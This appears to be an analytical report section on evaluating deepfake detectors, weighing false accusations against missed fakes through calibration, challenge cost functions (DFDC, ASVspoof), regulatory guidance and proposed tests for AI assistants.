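Some researchers choose a tolerable false-positive rate and report how many fakes a detector catches at that rate. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) emphasises the share of fakes caught at a 1% false-positive rate because wrongly flagging authentic media is a serious problem in content moderation.

Even a 1% false positive rate can be too high. If 2% of 10,000 items are fake and a detector catches 60% of the fakes at that rate, it correctly flags 120 fakes and wrongly flags 98 real items. The test also needs many real items, because with only 100 real photographs, a threshold set to give a 1% false positive rate depends on a single photograph.

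Pandey set the thresholds for Déjà VAE and its rivals by split conformal calibration, which uses only real photographs. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Set aside real photographs that the detector has not trained on.
2. Score them all and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose a target rate, such as 5%, and place the threshold so that about that share of the photographs score above it.
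4. Flag any new image that scores above the threshold.

With 99 photographs and a 5% target, the threshold is the 95th lowest score. A new real photograph from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The detector flags it only if it ranks in the top five, so the chance of a false accusation is 5%. This argument works for any detector, however bad, and needs no examples of fakes, which is useful because an operator can collect real photographs but can't know which image generator will appear next.

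The guarantee fails when new photographs differ from those in the calibration set. That is why AEROBLADE flagged 48% of blurred photographs at a threshold meant to flag 5%. Versions of another detector, RIGID, flagged about 18–22%, while SimLBR flagged only 4.2%, so the effect on the error rate depends on what each detector measures. The 5% is also only an average, and the rate for badly compressed photographs could be much higher. An operator could calibrate separately for compressed photographs, but would need enough authentic examples and a way to recognise which new files belong in that group.

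Calibration on real photographs also puts no limit on missed fakes. On the GenImage benchmark, Pandey's single-image detector caught 87.5% of fakes with the 5% target and 73.1% with the 1% target. The stricter setting lowered detection by 14.4 percentage points to avoid 4 points of false accusations. If 2% of items are fake, the stricter setting is worthwhile unless a miss is more than about 14 times as bad as a false accusation. If half are fake, it is worthwhile only if a false accusation is at least 3.6 times as bad as a miss. Someone who picks 1% because it sounds cautious is making an unexamined assumption about how common fakes are and how bad each error is.

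### Challenges that state a prevalence or a cost

Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge tried to correct for the large share of fakes in its test set. *Precision* is the share of a tool's accusations that are correct. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* defines a weighted version:

**weighted precision = correct accusations ÷ (correct accusations + α × false accusations)**

The factor α is the number of real videos per fake in ordinary traffic, divided by the same ratio in the test. Suppose a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real videos. In a test of 10,000 videos, half of them fake, it correctly flags 4,500 fakes and wrongly flags 250 real videos, so its ordinary precision is 95%. With α at 100, the value the researchers used in their published graph, its weighted precision is 15%. Reviewers would have to watch six or seven flagged videos to find one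 fake.

An α of 100 was still generous to detectors, since the researchers themselves suggested that fewer than one video in a million is a deepfake. *The Deepfake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Preview Dataset* (2019) had mentioned a ratio of ten million real videos to one fake. If one video in a million were fake, about one in every 56,000 videos the same detector flagged would be a deepfake.

Weighted precision adjusts for how common fakes are, but not for how much harm each error does. The organisers found it too small and noisy, so they ranked the entries by log loss instead. Log loss penalises a detector more heavily the less probability it gave to the right answer, and it penalises confident errors about real and fake videos equally. Always answering "50%" scores 0.69, and about 40% of submissions did worse.

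The winning entry would have been poor at protecting real footage. When it caught 90% of the fakes among videos from the internet, 54% of the videos it flagged were fake. If half of the internet videos were fake, as in the test set overall, it must have flagged about 77% of the real ones.

Speech researchers have been more explicit about how they weigh the two errors. According to *t-DCF* (2018), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has endorsed a cost function with stated error weights and prevalence in its speaker recognition evaluations since 1996. ASVspoof, a series of challenges on detecting faked speech, at first used the equal error rate instead, which is the error rate at the threshold where a detector misclassifies the same share of genuine speech as of faked speech. *Voice Spoofing Countermeasures* (2022) calls this threshold unsuitable for telephone banking,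 where nearly every caller is genuine. If ten of 10,000 callers are impostors and the equal error rate is 5%, the bank turns away about 500 genuine customers and misses an average of 0.5 impostors.

Later editions adopted cost functions. Readers have to be careful here, because the terms mean the opposite of what they mean in most tests of image detectors:

| Term in ASVspoof | What happened | Name in most detector tests |
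|---|---|---|
| Miss | The system rejected genuine speech | False positive |
| False alarm | The system accepted faked speech | False negative |

The usage comes from speaker verification, where the system is meant to detect the genuine user. *a-DCF* (2024) defines a miss as a target speaker mistaken for someone else, and a false alarm as someone else mistaken for the target. The latest challenge treats accepting a fake as a worse error than a false accusation, but a reader who didn't know this usage would think the opposite.

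Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024), in *ASVspoof 5*, set the cost of accepting a fake at 10, the cost of rejecting genuine speech at 1, and the prevalence of fakes at 5%. With F as the rate of false accusations and M as the rate of missed fakes, their score is:

**cost = β × F + M, where β = (1 ÷ 10) × (0.95 ÷ 0.05) = 1.9**

The formula treats a missed fake as ten times as bad as a false accusation. But because genuine recordings are 19 times as common, a percentage point on the false-accusation rate counts nearly twice as much as a point on the miss rate. Accuracy on a test set that is half fake gives the two rates equal weight. When 5% of the material is fake, this amounts to treating a miss as 19 times as bad as a false accusation, so it protects genuine speakers less than the formula does.

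Under the formula, a system that accepts everything as genuine has a cost of 1, so any detector with a higher cost does more harm than having none. *ASVspoof 2019* (2021) uses a similar comparison in its score, which divides a detector's cost by that of a default system that either accepts or rejects everything.

Two features of ASVspoof 5 limit what its ranking shows about real use. First, its main score uses the threshold that works best once the right answers are known, and real users don't have those answers. A secondary score uses a threshold fixed in advance. Second, the 10-to-1 ratio is an assumption, and it doesn't fit well with the part of the challenge in which an attacker posts a cloned voice on social media to defame someone. Public figures can also dismiss genuine recordings on social media as fake, and in that case wrongly calling a recording fake could do as much damage as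 missing a fake.

### Guidance from WITNESS, NIST and the EU

Official and civil-society guidance asks developers to measure false positives but mostly leaves them to decide how many are acceptable. WITNESS published *TRIED* ("Truly Innovative and Effective AI Detection"), a framework for evaluating detectors (anlen and Wojciak, 2025). Among many other questions, *TRIED* asks whether developers regularly assess the effects of false positives and false negatives, and whether their tool avoids labels such as "real" and "fake".

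Their cases show why a low false-positive rate isn't enough for someone whose recording is in dispute. A Ghanaian vice-presidential candidate dismissed a video of his own speech as a deepfake. Experts working with WITNESS confirmed that the video was authentic but found it hard to give evidence for this. An examiner can point to signs of manipulation, but finding none could mean either that the video is genuine or that the examiner missed something. In a Mexican case, journalists ran an original photograph and a deepfake through several public detectors, one of which labeled the original as manipulated.

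WITNESS (2025) urged NIST to build frameworks like TRIED into its planned standards for evaluating detection. According to anlen and Wojciak's summary, NIST's own report on synthetic content recommends giving users context along with a detector's result, and treats poor performance on noisy or reformatted files as something to improve. Neither point covers how a developer should trade one error against the other.

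The EU's voluntary code goes further in some respects. Independent experts wrote it to help companies comply with the transparency rules in the EU's AI Act (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). It mainly concerns the marks that AI companies put in their own output. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) requires companies that sign it to demonstrate low error rates both on their own marked content and on other content. It sets no numerical limit for those rates and doesn't specify how much of the other content must come from cameras or human authors. Companies test against their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist.

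The code's glossary defines the error rate as the probability of misclassifying content as AI-generated, which covers only false positives, but then, somewhat confusingly, suggests breaking the rate down further. It also warns that false positives can damage trust in a marking technique.

Several of the code's other provisions could help people whose real material is called fake:

- Detection results must indicate, where technically feasible, whether they rest on metadata, a watermark or forensic analysis.
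- Users must be able to download a digitally signed result that identifies the tool, the time and the exact file. This would expose an invented screenshot, though not a denier who tried five tools and kept one result.
- Companies must test whether attackers can copy or alter marks to misrepresent where something came from. Otherwise, someone could put an AI company's mark on a genuine photograph.

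The code treats forensic detection, which looks for signs of AI in unmarked files, as too immature to meet the Act's quality requirements. Companies may still offer it, and may restrict the results to verified experts such as journalists and fact-checkers. Restricting the results would make it harder for a casual denier to get a false verdict, but it would also prevent an ordinary witness from checking how a tool classifies their own video.

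### The case for weighting false accusations more heavily

In their article on detection tools, which GIJN republished from the Reuters Institute, anlen and Vázquez Llorente call plausible deniability the biggest threat from AI-generated audio and video. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* puts a low false-positive rate first because false positives burden moderators and users. Neither proposes a ratio for weighing the two errors, but both support giving false accusations extra weight when a tool judges journalism or testimony.

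The best argument for this is that real evidence is often irreplaceable. A witness to a killing may have only one video, and can't film the event again if people stop believing it. Someone exposing a fake can often find the original photograph or a telltale flaw, but the Ghanaian case shows how hard it can be to prove that a file is authentic. False accusations may also affect some groups more than others. According to anlen and Wojciak, experts found that the data behind popular deepfake detectors consisted largely of white faces, which made the tools more likely to label videos of people who aren't white as fake.

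The main objection is that a tool that rarely labels anything "fake" does little to defend real evidence, because its "real" labels show little about whether something is authentic. It also misses fabricated atrocities and confessions, which harm people too.

The reply is that a weak clearance leaves a recording about as credible as it was before, while a false accusation makes it less credible. Journalists can then use witnesses, other footage and the original file to show that the recording is genuine. This reply works when journalists can do those checks, but it is much less persuasive for a platform that has to make thousands of decisions an hour, with nobody checking the material it lets through.

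### The case for weighting missed fakes more heavily

In fraud, the harm from a miss is usually immediate and hard to undo. If a bank accepts a cloned voice, the customer's money may be gone within minutes, whereas a genuine customer the bank wrongly stops can answer another question or visit a branch. Wang and colleagues' 10-to-1 ratio reflects this view. *FakeCatcher* (2019), a paper on detecting fake portrait videos, likewise argues that false positives are preferable to misses in automatic monitoring systems when a person checks the flagged videos afterwards.

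The same paper gives the main objection, which is that too many false positives would leave reviewers checking everything by hand. Suppose one in 1,000 calls to a bank is fraudulent, and a detector catches 90% of fraudulent calls and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones. The bank would stop about 55 genuine customers for every impostor it caught.

A bank can meet this objection by matching its response to the strength of the evidence. If missing a fraud is ten times as bad as refusing a genuine customer, the bank should refuse a call only when the chance of fraud is above 9%. After a flag from this detector, the chance is only 1.8%, so the bank should not refuse the call. But if a quick call back does only a hundredth of the harm of a missed fraud, the bank should call back whenever the chance is above about 1%, so the flag is enough to justify calling back.

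The argument therefore depends on someone making that second check. On a public website, no one reviews the verdict before a user shares a screenshot of it. Settings that make sense in a bank's fraud department could do serious harm if a vendor offered them to the public unchanged.

The first two views apply the same cost formula to different uses, so they conflict less than they appear to. They do conflict when a tool with a single threshold serves everyone. For example, people could use one voice detector to check the same recording, first as a request to transfer money and later as evidence of a minister taking a bribe.

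### The case against a two-way verdict

A tool can avoid part of this conflict if it doesn't have to call every file "real" or "fake". It could also abstain, report how strongly the evidence points each way, or give the file's documented history.

**Abstention.** The cost formula can include a refusal to answer. Let R be the cost of giving no verdict, perhaps because a person must then check the item. If p is the probability that the item is fake, the tool should abstain whenever both possible verdicts have a higher expected cost than R:

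**R ÷ C_miss < p < 1 − R ÷ C_accusation**

If the penalty is 9 for a false accusation, 1 for a miss and 0.3 for an abstention, the tool should label an item real when the probability that it is fake is below 30%, label it fake when that probability is above about 97%, and abstain in between. Without the option to abstain, it should label the item fake above 90%.

Singh and colleagues distinguish this kind of abstention from a technical failure, such as a file that the software can't open. Users can learn something about the picture from an abstention, but a technical failure only gives them information about the software. Their own system once recorded each failed reading as 0.0, which meant "certainly real". These erroneous scores also got into the data they used to train the part that combined the detectors' scores. An evaluation should therefore count uncertain items and technical failures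 separately.

A tool could lower its measured error rate by abstaining on the hard cases. If it flags 10 of 1,000 real photographs as fake, clears 490 and abstains on 500, its false-positive rate is 1% of all the photographs but 2% of those it judged. Publishing both rates and the number of abstentions would make this visible. Readers' reactions to "unsure" are harder to control. In the experiment with ChatGPT 3.5, that verdict made false headlines more believable.

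**Evidential strength.** A tool could instead report a likelihood ratio and leave users to apply their own estimates of prevalence and cost. ASVspoof 5 encouraged teams to submit scores of this kind and tested them with a measure called C_llr. With LR as the ratio in favour of genuine speech, it is:

**C_llr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) for genuine items + average of log₂(1 + LR) for fakes]**

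Lower scores are better, and a system that always reports no evidence either way (a likelihood ratio of 1) scores 1. A genuine recording that the system rates 100 times more likely under the "fake" hypothesis adds a penalty of 6.7, while one rated 100 times more likely under "genuine" adds 0.01. The measure penalizes confident false accusations heavily, and equally confident misses by the same amount. Users must decide for themselves how to weigh the two errors.

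The obvious objection is that most users can't do this calculation. Fact-checkers often told WITNESS that they found confidence scores hard to interpret, and the public is unlikely to do better. A ratio measured on clean recordings can also be badly wrong for noisy ones. Supporters can reply that people already misread unexplained percentages, and that experts could receive the ratio while the public receives a short description of its meaning and limits. This reply seems right for courts and newsrooms, but nobody in these sources has shown that the public would understand the description.

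**Provenance.** The EU code relies mainly on records of origin, requiring signed metadata and watermarks in AI output. anlen and Wojciak argue that detectors are still necessary because uneven adoption and digital divides make universal provenance records impossible. Provenance records are therefore best used to support items that have them, without penalizing items that don't.

None of these alternatives removes the need to weigh the errors. An editor who receives "inconclusive" or a ratio of 5 still has to decide whether to publish the picture. The advantage is that an editor, not a software company, makes that decision, and the editor knows what the picture shows and who could suffer.

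### What a useful test report would contain

Readers can apply their own weights only if a report gives both error rates and the counts behind them. There is no settled standard for what detection tools should disclose, and anlen and Wojciak suggest factsheets modelled on "model cards", the short documents that describe an AI model's purpose and limits. For judging false accusations and misses, such a factsheet would need:

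- both error rates for each type of media, such as photographs, video, speech and screenshots, and for each kind of processing, such as blur, compression and resizing;
- the same rates for different languages and groups of people;
- the number of real and fake items in each group, with confidence intervals;
- separate counts of abstentions and technical failures;
- the threshold, the version of the tool, the date, and whether retouched photographs count as fake;
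- the prevalence that any claim about everyday use assumes;
- the best choice at several prevalences and cost ratios.

Measuring a false-positive rate of about 5% to within two percentage points takes roughly 450 real items. A test of five kinds of processing would need that many for each kind, or about 2,250 in all, unless it reused the same photographs.

The last item on the list takes little extra work. Pandey's results for GenImage, for example, are enough to compare the 5% setting, the 1% setting and using no detector at all, which means accepting every image as real:

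| Cost of a false accusation : cost of a miss | Cheapest choice if 2% are fake | Cheapest choice if 50% are fake |
|---|---|---|
| 10:1 | No detector | 1% setting |
| 1:1 | 1% setting | 5% setting |
| 1:10 | 1% setting | 5% setting |
| 1:20 | 5% setting | 5% setting |

A human rights group and a bank could both use this table, even if they weigh the two errors differently. It also shows that using no detector can be the best choice, which a ranking of detectors never shows. The table assumes false-positive rates of 5% and 1%, but the rates are often different for blurred and compressed photographs, so a full report would repeat the table for those.

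### What tests of assistants should add

An assistant usually answers in words, so testers can't adjust a threshold and have to count its answers. A fairer test than the existing ones, which mostly use false claims, would include at least four kinds of item:

| Item | Right answer | False accusation |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic picture, true caption | Real and correctly described | "AI-generated", "altered", or "old or from elsewhere" |
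| Authentic picture, false caption | Real but misdescribed | "AI-generated" or "altered" |
| Fabricated picture | Fake | None possible; "real" is a missed fake |
| True report of a recent event | True | "That didn't happen" |

The second row would catch errors like Gemini's claim that real footage of a market fire was AI-generated. A simple true-or-false test would mark that answer correct, because the post containing the footage was misleading.

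Recent events need special care because an assistant that does well on last year's news may still deny this morning's. Testers should ask within hours of the event, record the time, and ask again later, since the answer may improve once more articles appear. They would have to keep replacing the questions as new models learn about the old events. They should test the public version, with its normal web search, and upload the picture instead of a link.

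An evaluation should ask about each picture several times, with neutral and leading questions, in more than one language, and using both the original file and a screenshot. It should report the share of wrong answers and the share of pictures that received at least one wrong answer. Suppose two assistants each call real pictures fake in 10% of their answers, but one always fails on the same tenth of the pictures and the other fails at random. After ten attempts at each picture, the first will have called 10% of them fake at least once, and the second about 65%. A test with one question per picture would rate the two the same, even though a persistent denier could get the second to call far more real pictures fake.
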